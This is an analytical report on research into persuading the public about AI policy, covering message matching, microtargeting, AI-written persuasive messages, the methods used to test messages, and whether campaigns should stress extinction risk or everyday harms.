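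Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the values of people who might otherwise oppose it. A campaign for an AI law could tell conservatives that the law protects families and national sovereignty, and tell liberals that it protects vulnerable people from powerful companies. In theory, people resist a policy less when supporting it doesn't seem to betray their values or their side. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, reports mixed evidence on whether moral appeals change what people do.

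Prior attitude matters partly because people who already agree with a message can't move much further toward it, while people who disagree may argue against it. The Swiss voters in Bechtel's experiment moved further toward their own party whichever side the message was on. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written messages opposing participants' starting positions generally moved them toward the other side.

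Tolerance of ambiguity is how readily people accept new, incomplete or contradictory information, and most forecasts about AI fit that description. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that people with low tolerance jump to a conclusion and ignore the details, so the way a forecast presents its details should matter mainly to people with high tolerance. The opposite prediction is about as plausible, and they also cite research in which people who want quick, definite answers were more susceptible to framing.

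### What hundreds of matching experiments found

Most of these theories predict that a message is more persuasive if it fits what the reader wants or values. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, pooled 702 experiments on this kind of matching, with 206,482 participants. In a typical example, people who care a lot about fitting in see an advertisement about what others do, while people who care less see one about the product's quality.

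Matched messages were more persuasive than comparison messages, with an average effect of *r* = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22), or about 0.40 standard deviations. This is twice the median effect of the 30 message choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed. It is also well above the 0.06 to 0.10 that earlier reviews found for tailoring health messages, mostly to demographics, beliefs or past behavior.

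How much matching seems to help depends on the alternative.

| What the matched message competed with | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the reader's motives | 0.30 |
| A message that neither fits nor conflicts with them | 0.19 |
| A generic message that goes to everyone | 0.17 |

The most useful of these figures is 0.17, the advantage over a generic message, because that is what a campaign would otherwise send everyone. If half of the people who read the generic message did what it asked, about 63% of those who read the matched one would. The advantage was also 0.17 when researchers measured each person's motives, and 0.14 when they guessed them from something else, such as nationality, as a campaign working from a voter file does. It was 0.22 when they induced the motive themselves, as Pavey and Churchill did with freedom. However, these figures come from different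 studies, which also differed in other ways.

The averages could overstate how well matching would work for AI policy. Students made up the samples in 64% of the studies, and matching worked better for consumer products than for health. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign of publication bias overall, but tests of whether a trait changed a message's effect were often only just statistically significant, a pattern that selective reporting would produce.

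The results also vary widely. Most of the 95% prediction intervals run from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about one matching effect in ten is −0.20 or worse, meaning the matched message does clearly worse than its competitor.

### The cost of a mismatch

Matching a message to its readers appears most effective when compared with a message that conflicts with their motives, so part of its benefit may come from not annoying people. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) tested this in two experiments.

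In the first experiment, 689 Americans imagined visiting a recycling facility that wanted volunteers, and each read about a drawback of volunteering there. One group read about a vague drawback, such as most days being less pleasant than the tour. The others read about one that threatened a particular motive for volunteering. For example, people who wanted to learn might read that the supervisor could give them inaccurate information. Willingness to volunteer averaged 4.90 out of 7 after a vague drawback, 4.01 when the drawback threatened one of the reader's weaker motives and 3.54 when it threatened a stronger one.

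The vague drawback may have sounded milder, so the gap between 4.01 and 3.54 is better evidence that motives matter. Even this gap partly compares different drawbacks, because some motives were strong for nearly everyone. But when each motive was analyzed separately, the stronger mismatch still did worse in 32 of 36 comparisons.

Their second experiment compared mismatched messages with matched ones. In it, 1,101 Americans each saw one of three advertisements for a fictional nonprofit that worked to reduce crime. In the liberal version, the nonprofit offered services such as education to people with criminal records. In the conservative version, it set up neighborhood watch groups, and in the neutral version, it arranged meetings with community leaders. The table shows the attitudes toward the nonprofit that the published regression predicts for three kinds of reader, in standard deviations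 from the overall average.

| Reader | Liberal version | Neutral version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 0.51 | 0.28 | −1.05 |
| Moderate | −0.01 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Strongly conservative | −0.52 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Among strong liberals, matched messages scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the neutral version, and mismatched messages scored about 1.3 lower. Among strong conservatives, matched messages scored about 0.4 higher and mismatched messages about 0.8 lower. Moderates liked the neutral version best.

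Suppose a campaign knows that a reader is either strongly liberal or strongly conservative, but not which. With these numbers, it should send the liberal version only if it is at least 77% sure the reader is liberal, and the conservative version only if it is at least about 79% sure the reader is conservative. Otherwise it should send the neutral version, because the loss from a mismatched version is larger than the gain from a matched one. The thresholds for moral reframing could be lower, because these advertisements openly labeled the nonprofit's goals as liberal or conservative, and a subtler appeal to values might offend fewer people.

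### Political microtargeting

Microtargeting uses personal data, often on several traits at once, to choose a message for each voter. It became notorious after the 2016 US elections, when the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) measured how much microtargeting adds to an ordinary campaign.

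*Study*, from MIT News, describes an experiment in which researchers first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy (an immigration bill or universal basic income) or one of many video advertisements for or against it. They trained a machine learning model on the responses, then used it to choose advertisements for some of more than 5,000 new participants. Others saw the advertisement that had done best overall or one picked at random, and a control group got only the basic information.

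Choosing advertisements by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best one. Adding more traits brought no further benefit. If the best advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, for example, a 70% gain would mean the targeted ones moved it by 3.4. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller still in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

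A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a prewritten set. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports an experiment with 8,587 people and four political issues. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, wrote messages using a reader's true political and demographic details, false details or none. All three kinds of message persuaded people, but those based on true details had no advantage over the best untargeted message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-generated messages and conversations mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and microtargeting did not clearly beat a single generic message either. Newer models may be better at tailoring than GPT-4 was.

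*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports more favorable results from four studies that matched political advertisements to personality. In a simulation based on the results, replacing a typical mismatched advertisement with a perfectly matched one moved another 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of a five-point scale of how persuasive they found the advertisement. Such ratings measure which message people prefer, not whether it changed their minds. The studies also compared matched advertisements only with worse-matched ones, whereas the two experiments with AI-written messages compared matched messages with a good generic one. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in three further studies that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of personality-matched advertisements (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive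 advantage*).

Even where personalizing an advertisement helps, choosing a better one may help more. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalyzed published data and found that the differences between advertisements were typically far larger than the effect of personalizing one. A campaign with little money should probably test more messages before it buys data about its readers.

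### The "AI unemployment" experiments

Wu and colleagues studied a message about AI in seven online experiments with 1,907 people on Credamo, a Chinese survey platform. In the basic version, everyone read a fictional forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group then read a list of the affected industries. Another read the same list with a percentage for each industry, as in "About 8% of jobs replaced by AI will come from logistics". The percentages ranged from 7% to 10% and added up to 58%.

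Wu and colleagues call the plain list a factor frame and the list with percentages a probability frame, although the percentages describe shares of jobs, not the chance that the forecast will come true. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate ten statements about the threat from AI, including the claim that AI directly threatens human safety and well-being in the long run.

In the first experiment, a third group saw only the 58% figure. They felt about as threatened as people who saw the plain list, while people who saw the list with percentages felt less threatened. Naming the industries therefore didn't alarm people, but adding percentages seemed to calm them. The table shows the average threat ratings in the other six experiments.

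| Experiment | People | What changed | Plain list | List with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | Tested perceived likelihood as an explanation | 4.86 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 266 | Two broad categories, with 28% and 30% | 4.71 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 268 | Percentages that added up to 59% | 4.65 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 264 | Measured tolerance of ambiguity | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| 6 | 261 | Asked about support for AI research | 4.59 | 3.95 |
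| 7 | 260 | Asked which jobs people would recommend | 4.39 | 3.93 |

The gaps are about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change in wording. Other answers changed too. In Experiment 6, average support for AI research policies was 5.25 after the list with percentages and 4.68 after the plain list. In Experiment 7, people who saw percentages were more willing to recommend jobs highly exposed to AI, such as purchasing agent (3.70 against 3.17), and slightly less willing to recommend less exposed ones, such as fitness trainer (4.85 against 5.08).

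Wu and colleagues' explanation is that people who read a plain list add up the industries as evidence, while people who read percentages average them, and an average of about 8% sounds small. Consistent with this, people who saw percentages thought mass unemployment less likely (57 out of 100 in Experiment 4, compared with 62 for the plain list). But perceived likelihood accounts for only an estimated 17% to 46% of the difference in threat in Experiments 2 to 5, so most of the difference must come from something else.

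People may have misread the percentages. If 8% of the replaced jobs come from logistics, the shares for all industries should add up to 100%, not 58%. A puzzled reader might conclude that AI will take 8% of the jobs in logistics, a much milder forecast that would reasonably worry them less. Experiment 3 used larger percentages to rule out small numbers as the cause, but 28% and 30% are still well below 58%. The problem is clear in the English translation, though the original Chinese may be less confusing.

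### Why a subgroup finding needs so many people

Only Experiment 5 bears on matching. The percentages lowered the threat rating by 0.66 points among people with high tolerance of ambiguity and by 0.12 among people with low tolerance, a drop that could easily be due to chance. This fits Wu and colleagues' prediction, but a sample of 264 people is too small to establish it.

As in the earlier example of teachers and engineers, detecting a difference in effect between two groups of equal size takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If the difference is half as big as the overall effect, the standard error must also be halved, which takes another four times as many people, or 16 times in all.

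For example, suppose a leaflet raises support for an AI law by 4 points and opinion is about evenly split. An experiment needs about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the leaflet raises support by 5 points among nurses and 3 points among accountants, an experiment needs about 78,400 people to have the same chance of detecting the 2-point difference.

Experiment 5 shows the same problem in real data. The standard error was 0.12 points for the average effect and about 0.24 for the difference between people with high and low tolerance of ambiguity. The estimated difference was 0.54 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.1 to 1.0, so tolerance could matter a great deal or hardly at all. Participants filled in the tolerance questionnaire after reading the forecast, and the forecast may have affected their answers.

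Wu and colleagues chose a sample of about 266 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations. They would have needed about 4,250 to have the same chance of detecting a difference in effect half that size between people with high and low tolerance.

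## How messages are tested and what each test measures

Few campaigns can recruit tens of thousands of people to test messages, so most choose among cheaper tests. Some measure message preference (how compelling people say a message is), and others measure the persuasion effect (how much the message changes people's views). A message can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

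MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, measures preference. Each person sees several short lists, often of four messages, and picks the most and least compelling message on each. Suppose a jobs message and an extinction message each appear 300 times. People pick the jobs message as most compelling 150 times and as least compelling 30 times, so a simple score is (150 − 30)/300, or 0.40. They pick the extinction message as most compelling 45 times and as least compelling 165 times, for a score of −0.40.

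Forced choice stops people from calling every message "very compelling", a habit that makes ordinary ratings hard to use. But the scores are only relative, so the best of ten bad messages still gets a high score. A message that half of people love and half hate scores about zero, the same as one that nobody notices.

Suppose the same two messages are tested in a randomized experiment. One group reads the jobs message, another the extinction message, and a control group reads neither. Everyone then says whether they are concerned about AI taking jobs and about AI causing extinction. The table shows invented results for the harm each message is about.

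| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff rank among ten messages | 1st | 10th |
| Concerned about this harm, control group | 80% | 40% |
| Concerned about this harm, after reading | 82% | 50% |
| Persuasion effect | +2 points | +10 points |

The jobs message could rank first because most people already agree with it. That agreement also leaves fewer people to persuade, but this ceiling effect explains only part of why the jobs message persuaded 2 people in every 100 while the extinction message persuaded 10. Among people who weren't already concerned, the jobs message persuaded 2 of 20 (10%) and the extinction message persuaded 10 of 60 (17%).

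The ranking can help a campaign choose the headline of a leaflet, since people may read on if they like the first line. The persuasion effects can help it decide which worry to raise. Neither result shows which message wins support for a bill, because people can grow more worried about extinction without wanting a new law. To find out, the experimenters would have to ask all three groups about the bill. If 60% of the control group supported it, compared with 65% of those who read about jobs and 62% of those who read about extinction, the jobs message would be the better choice for winning support.

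People can rate a message highly without being persuaded by it, although some researchers treat preference as a good guide to persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, across 40 cases. But a correlation across people doesn't show which message a campaign should choose. People who already support an AI law will tend to rate any message for it highly and to support the law afterward, so ratings and attitudes will be correlated even if the best-liked message persuades nobody.

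*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that compared messages directly. People rated many short messages, and they rated several above a standard public health message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of four messages or none. All four raised intentions to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently beat the standard one. A message about reciprocity seemed more effective at first but showed no advantage when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later.

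### Dial tests and split question wording

In a dial test, a few dozen people watch a speech or video while turning a dial, say from 0 to 100, to show how they feel about what they hear. The result is a graph of the average reaction second by second, so a writer can see which sentence people disliked. A moderator often leads a focus group discussion afterward. The firm Engagious has run dial tests of AI messages.

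In a dial test with 30 people whose ratings typically vary by 20 points around the average, the average rating has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a small dip may be chance. A large dip may reflect disagreement, boredom or fear, and fear may be what the writer intended. In the group discussion, one confident speaker can sway the rest. A dial test is useful for editing, such as cutting a sentence that confuses people, but without a control group it can't show that the message changed anyone's mind.

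Pollsters can also split a sample at random and ask each half the same question in different words. The gap between the halves shows how much the answer depends on the wording. It doesn't measure persuasion, since different wording may change a person's answer without changing their view.

In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans and estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support using three other wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. In its question, Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed.

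When two polls word a question differently and the more neutral wording gets less support, the wording may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it. Polls also differ in their timing, samples and other ways. Rethink Priorities found 70% support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, while a Monmouth University poll three months earlier had found 55% with nearly the same wording. A pollster can test the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The results can help in wording a ballot question, or show whether a claimed majority remains when the question is worded less favorably.

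### Randomized survey experiments

A randomized survey experiment estimates the persuasion effect directly. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 such experiments, which left-leaning American campaigns commissioned from the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched one of 617 video ads or, in the control groups, an unrelated video on a topic such as texting while driving. The dataset included every eligible test, so campaigns couldn't withhold unfavorable results.

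The average ad raised support for the campaign's candidate by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale in the 2018 races, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviation of the true effects across ads was 1.4 points in the 2018 races (as corrected in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*), 0.5 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.3 in the presidential race. Ads 50% better than average are therefore common, but the differences are small in absolute terms.

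Even a well-run survey experiment can exaggerate a message's effect, because some people who have just read a warning about AI will guess which answer the researcher hopes for and give it. Researchers call this a demand effect. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because only the group that reads the warning gets a hint about the desired answer. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example, the control group read no headlines. Comparing two AI warnings is safer than comparing a warning with nothing, because both groups get roughly the same hint.

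Effects also fade, and most of these experiments measure them within minutes of showing the message. Suppose one message raises support by 6 points but loses half its effect every week, while another raises it by 4 points and loses half every four weeks. The first has the larger effect on the day of the test, but four weeks later its effect is about 0.4 points and the other's is 2. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether some messages' effects last longer than others'. A campaign whose vote is months away should therefore survey the same people again after a few weeks.

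A survey experiment shows which tested message most changes the stated opinions of people who pay attention to it, if everyone stays in the study and demand effects are small. It doesn't measure how many people would notice the message in a mailbox or a social media feed.

### Before-and-after surveys

In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer a question, receive the message, and then answer the question again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind from an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments,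 and the audience asked questions for another 13.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and it could only move from one range to another. Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

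| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

There was no control group to rule out the possibility that outside events changed people's minds, but this is a minor concern because little happens in an hour. A demand effect is a bigger concern, because the audience had just heard the speaker argue for a high number and may have answered to match. Anonymous answers reduce the social pressure to do so, but people still know which answer the speaker favors.

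The average increase of 6.4 points leaves out another 40 people who took the first survey but not the second. If none of them had changed their minds, the average increase would have been 4.4 points, and it would have been even smaller if skeptics had left early.

The results by familiarity suggest that newcomers' views are easier to change, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand. The drop among experts comes from two people.

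The attendees had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. When YouGov asked American voters the priority question in July 2023, 70% agreed. The audience survey gives organizers some reason to hold more such events for similar audiences. It doesn't show whether the same talk would persuade people who didn't attend, which argument worked, or whether the change lasted.

The organizers could have strengthened the design by surveying a random half of the audience on arrival and the other half on the way out, so that nobody saw the same question twice. To measure lasting change, they could have allocated tickets by lottery and surveyed winners and losers a month later.

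### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Some surveys skip the initial measurement of people's views and only ask whether a message changed them. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were friends and family, and 80 came from the paid survey platform Prolific. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 19% reported no change, and 2% said they had become less concerned.

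Wilson concludes that changing what people think about AI risk is highly tractable. The 79% figure is weak evidence for that. The answer scale had three options for growing more concerned (slightly, moderately and much) and only one for growing less concerned, which hinted at the expected answer. Nobody in the study read an unrelated text for comparison, so there is no way to tell how many people would have reported more concern anyway.

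Asking people how their attitude changed is also unreliable. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found that they often report their current attitude instead. A reader who was already very worried may tick "much more concerned" to say that she is very worried. In the invented jobs experiment, this could produce a large majority of "more concerned" answers even though concern rose by only 2 points. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* restates the evidence that answers to such questions often indicate even the direction of an effect incorrectly.

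A proposed alternative to asking people directly whether their view has changed is to ask for their current view and then what it would have been without the new information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compares the two methods after a new COVID variant appeared. The direct question found that 39% of people were more concerned, while the alternative found 17%. SurveyMonkey sells surveys and had no true figure to check against, but the gap shows how much of the 79% could be due to how the question was asked. People may also misremember or misjudge what they would have thought, so a control group is still better.

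The comparison between the four texts is sounder, because Wilson assigned the texts at random. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest (1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3), and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally scored lowest (1.24). But with 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance. Wilson reports a medium effect size (Cohen's *f*) and interprets it as the texts' impact on concern, but it measures how much the four texts differed from one another. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount. The pilot supports running a larger test of the loss-of-control story against the other three texts and an unrelated one.

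### Clicks on advertisements

Clicks have the advantage of being real behavior. The AI Safety and Governance Fund ran ads explaining existential risk from AI on Reddit, where users can vote posts up or down. It reports that users clicked on the ads 3% to 5% of the time, and up to 15% in some audiences, at about $0.10 per click. About 75% of the votes were upvotes, compared with less than half for almost all ordinary ads. Of those who clicked, 5% to 6% then clicked the share button.

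These figures show that the ads attracted interest cheaply and didn't annoy most of the people who voted on them. They don't measure persuasion, and the fund says it doesn't know how much most people changed their minds. People who clicked may already have been worried. At the same click rate, each newly concerned person would cost $5 if the ad made one clicker in 50 concerned, but $500 if it made one in 5,000 concerned.

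Comparing the click rates of two ads is also risky if the platform shows each ad to the users it expects to click, because the ads then reach different people. The news site Upworthy avoided this problem by randomly assigning headlines to readers. But as *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) notes, Upworthy's data record only how often a headline appeared and how often people clicked on it. They can't show what kind of person clicked or what anyone believed afterward. Click tests are a good way to choose a headline or thumbnail. To learn whether the page behind the link persuades anyone, a campaign could send a random half of clickers to an unrelated page and survey both halves later.

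### Field experiments and the gap between support and action

A field experiment randomly assigns messages to people in ordinary life. A campaign might mail a leaflet to a random half of a voter list, or email a random half of a legislature, and later compare what the two halves say or do. The comparison includes people who ignored the message, so it is the best guide to whether a campaign should pay to send it again.

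Field tests are also likely to find small effects. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters in American general elections. According to the teaching site PoliSciData, one exception is that researchers can find an effect from contact long before election day if they measure it immediately, but the effect tends to fade. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that ads have about one hundredth as much effect on voters in the field as on people in surveys. Opinions on AI laws may be easier to change, though, because voters choosing between a Republican and a Democrat mostly know which they prefer.

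Field experiments are expensive when effects are small because they need many participants. If one in five recipients reads a leaflet and it shifts readers' opinions by 5 percentage points, the average shift across everyone on the mailing list is 1 point. Detecting an effect that small takes about 78,400 people if opinion is evenly split, so a campaign that mails 2,000 leaflets and finds no effect can't conclude that the leaflet doesn't work.

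Survey answers may also require no commitment. In the same 2023 poll in which 51% supported a pause, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Some answers may be pseudo-opinions, which people form on the spot when asked. Nadel (2025), in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned and the few who join a group or press a politician.

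Nadel, who directs the research organization Social Change Lab, proposed testing messages about several AI harms by measuring whether people then signed a petition or joined a campaign. For an advocacy group, this is a better measure than stated concern. But the plan divided about 1,600 people among eight conditions, or about 200 in each. If about 10% of people sign without a message, the experiment would reliably detect a message's effect only if it nearly doubled the number of signatures.

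Surveys may identify the most effective message even when they overstate how many people will act. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. A campaign short of money could therefore choose its message with a survey experiment, then use a field experiment to check whether that message changes behavior.

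### What testing is worth

Messages need testing because experienced campaigners are poor at predicting which ones work. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) collected 22,763 predictions from 1,524 political practitioners about 172 written messages on 21 issues. Both practitioners and members of the public did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public (AlphaGalileo, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*).

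The finding may not hold for every kind of message. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and behavioral science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

General rules don't replace testing either. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the ads for features such as tone, emotion and type of speaker, then checked whether any feature predicted success from one set of elections to another. Only "pushiness" did so consistently. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier ads raised a candidate's favorability more than less pushy ads did, but they didn't do more to raise people's intention to vote for the candidate.

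They then simulated Senate campaigns that could spend money on either testing or airing ads. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make, that each survey respondent costs $2.50 and that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200. Campaigns did best when they spent about 10% to 13% of their media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 1,600 votes on top of the 5,000 expected without tests, and one with $5 million would gain about 15,200 on top of 25,000. These gains depend on the untested assumption that ads' effects vary as much in the field, relative to their average, as they do in surveys. Four of the eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, though academics from outside the company analyzed the data.

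AI risk groups often have far less to spend. Suppose opinion is evenly split and a group writes ten messages whose true effects average 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. It shows each message to 1,000 people and keeps another 1,000 as a control group. On average, the top-scoring message will appear to move opinion by 4.9 points, but its true effect will be 2.8, because a top score usually reflects chance as well as a better message.

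The message that wins the test is about 40% more persuasive than one chosen at random. But at $2.50 per person the test costs $27,500, more than the roughly $23,000 that the AI Safety and Governance Fund had raised for its message testing. If persuasion grows in proportion to spending, the test pays for itself only when a group has a combined budget of more than about $94,000 for testing and advertising. Groups with smaller budgets could share a test.

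Language models might make testing much cheaper by replacing the respondents. A campaign could prompt a model to answer as a 55-year-old nurse, show it a leaflet and record the answer, then repeat this for thousands of simulated voters. The results so far are poor. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which the best current models scored 40.80 out of 100 for matching the answers of groups of people. A simple program based on word frequencies predicted reactions to posts better than simulated people did. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center article from September 30, 2026, whose title gives the answer "Not really" to the question of whether AI can stand in for human survey-takers.

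Simulated readers can overstate or understate a message's effect. They overstated the effect of rewriting headlines in one study, while in another the models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect in Upworthy's experiments. A campaign therefore can't correct the results by scaling them by a fixed amount. After checking whether a model would have picked the winners of earlier tests on people, the campaign could still use it to cut a hundred drafts to ten before paying for human respondents.

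## Extinction or everyday harms in messages to the public

Campaigners who want the public to worry about AI disagree about which harm to emphasize. Some say that extinction sounds too remote and that people will act only to protect their jobs or their children. Others fear that a campaign about jobs will lead to laws about jobs that don't address the risk of extinction. Critics of both groups say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, which used different kinds of tests.

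### The Seismic message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a message test from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. They wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. The team weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

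| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | People tended to pick these messages as least compelling |
| Mental health | The same, largely because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete harms in people's own lives score higher than abstract ones. The top and bottom of the table fit that conclusion, but the middle doesn't, because inequality and mental health, which are everyday harms, scored below weapons that could kill millions.

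Chance differences in who took part matter little here, because each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages, divided by 18), enough to measure its score precisely. But each theme had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect a theme's average. Without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," the mental health theme would have averaged zero instead of a negative score. Another writer might have produced better messages about mental health or extinction.

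The test also had no control group, so all 18 messages may have made people more willing to sign a petition, or none may have. Extinction messages came last, but the ranking doesn't show whether they had an effect, so it doesn't support the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

Ranking first also doesn't show that jobs messages lead people to act. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks that way could pick the jobs message as most compelling every time and then retrain instead of contacting a senator.

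The abstract of the preprint's November 9, 2025 version calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The results are slightly less uniform, since the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The team revised the preprint on November 12.

### Three explanations for the low ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things unconnected to themselves. All three apply to a message about extinction, but most don't apply to one about a chatbot harming a teenager. The team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

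The claim about death draws on terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of dying by clinging to their cultural beliefs and self-esteem. In a typical experiment, psychologists ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. If the theory is right, the reminder of death, called mortality salience, makes people defend their worldview more strongly, for instance by judging a critic of their country more harshly.

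The replication record is mixed. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues covered 277 experiments and found an average *r* of 0.35, which is large for social psychology. But in Many Labs 4 (Klein and colleagues, 2022), 17 laboratories repeated a classic mortality salience experiment with about 1,550 participants and found no effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that an effect did appear among the larger laboratories that had followed that advice. One failed replication can't refute hundreds of experiments, but publication bias would also produce a large average from small published studies.

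Even if the mortality salience effect were reliable, it would only weakly support the argument, because defending one's worldview is not the same as ignoring a warning. The health trials are more relevant, since many fear appeals describe fatal diseases and still work on average. If extinction messages fail because they rarely give readers anything useful to do, a campaign should add a credible request and doesn't need to switch to a different harm.

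The thought of mass death doesn't always stop people from acting. In June 1982, hundreds of thousands of people filled New York's Central Park to protest against nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues' own data provide weaker evidence of this, since messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about two everyday themes. They suggest that global security concerns had raised the scores, and note that the survey took place just before *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, appeared on Netflix.

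That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens their case, because if news about war can make people receptive to messages about mass death, news about AI might make them receptive to messages about extinction. A defender could answer that nuclear weapons were never abstract, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima. The obstacle would then be a lack of vivid examples rather than an aversion to death.

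The claim about exponential growth has better experimental support. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who extend an exponentially growing series by intuition usually guess far too low. If an AI system's abilities double every six months, they will be 1,024 times as great in five years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every six months will predict abilities only 11 times as great. That person might reasonably think dangerous AI is several decades away.

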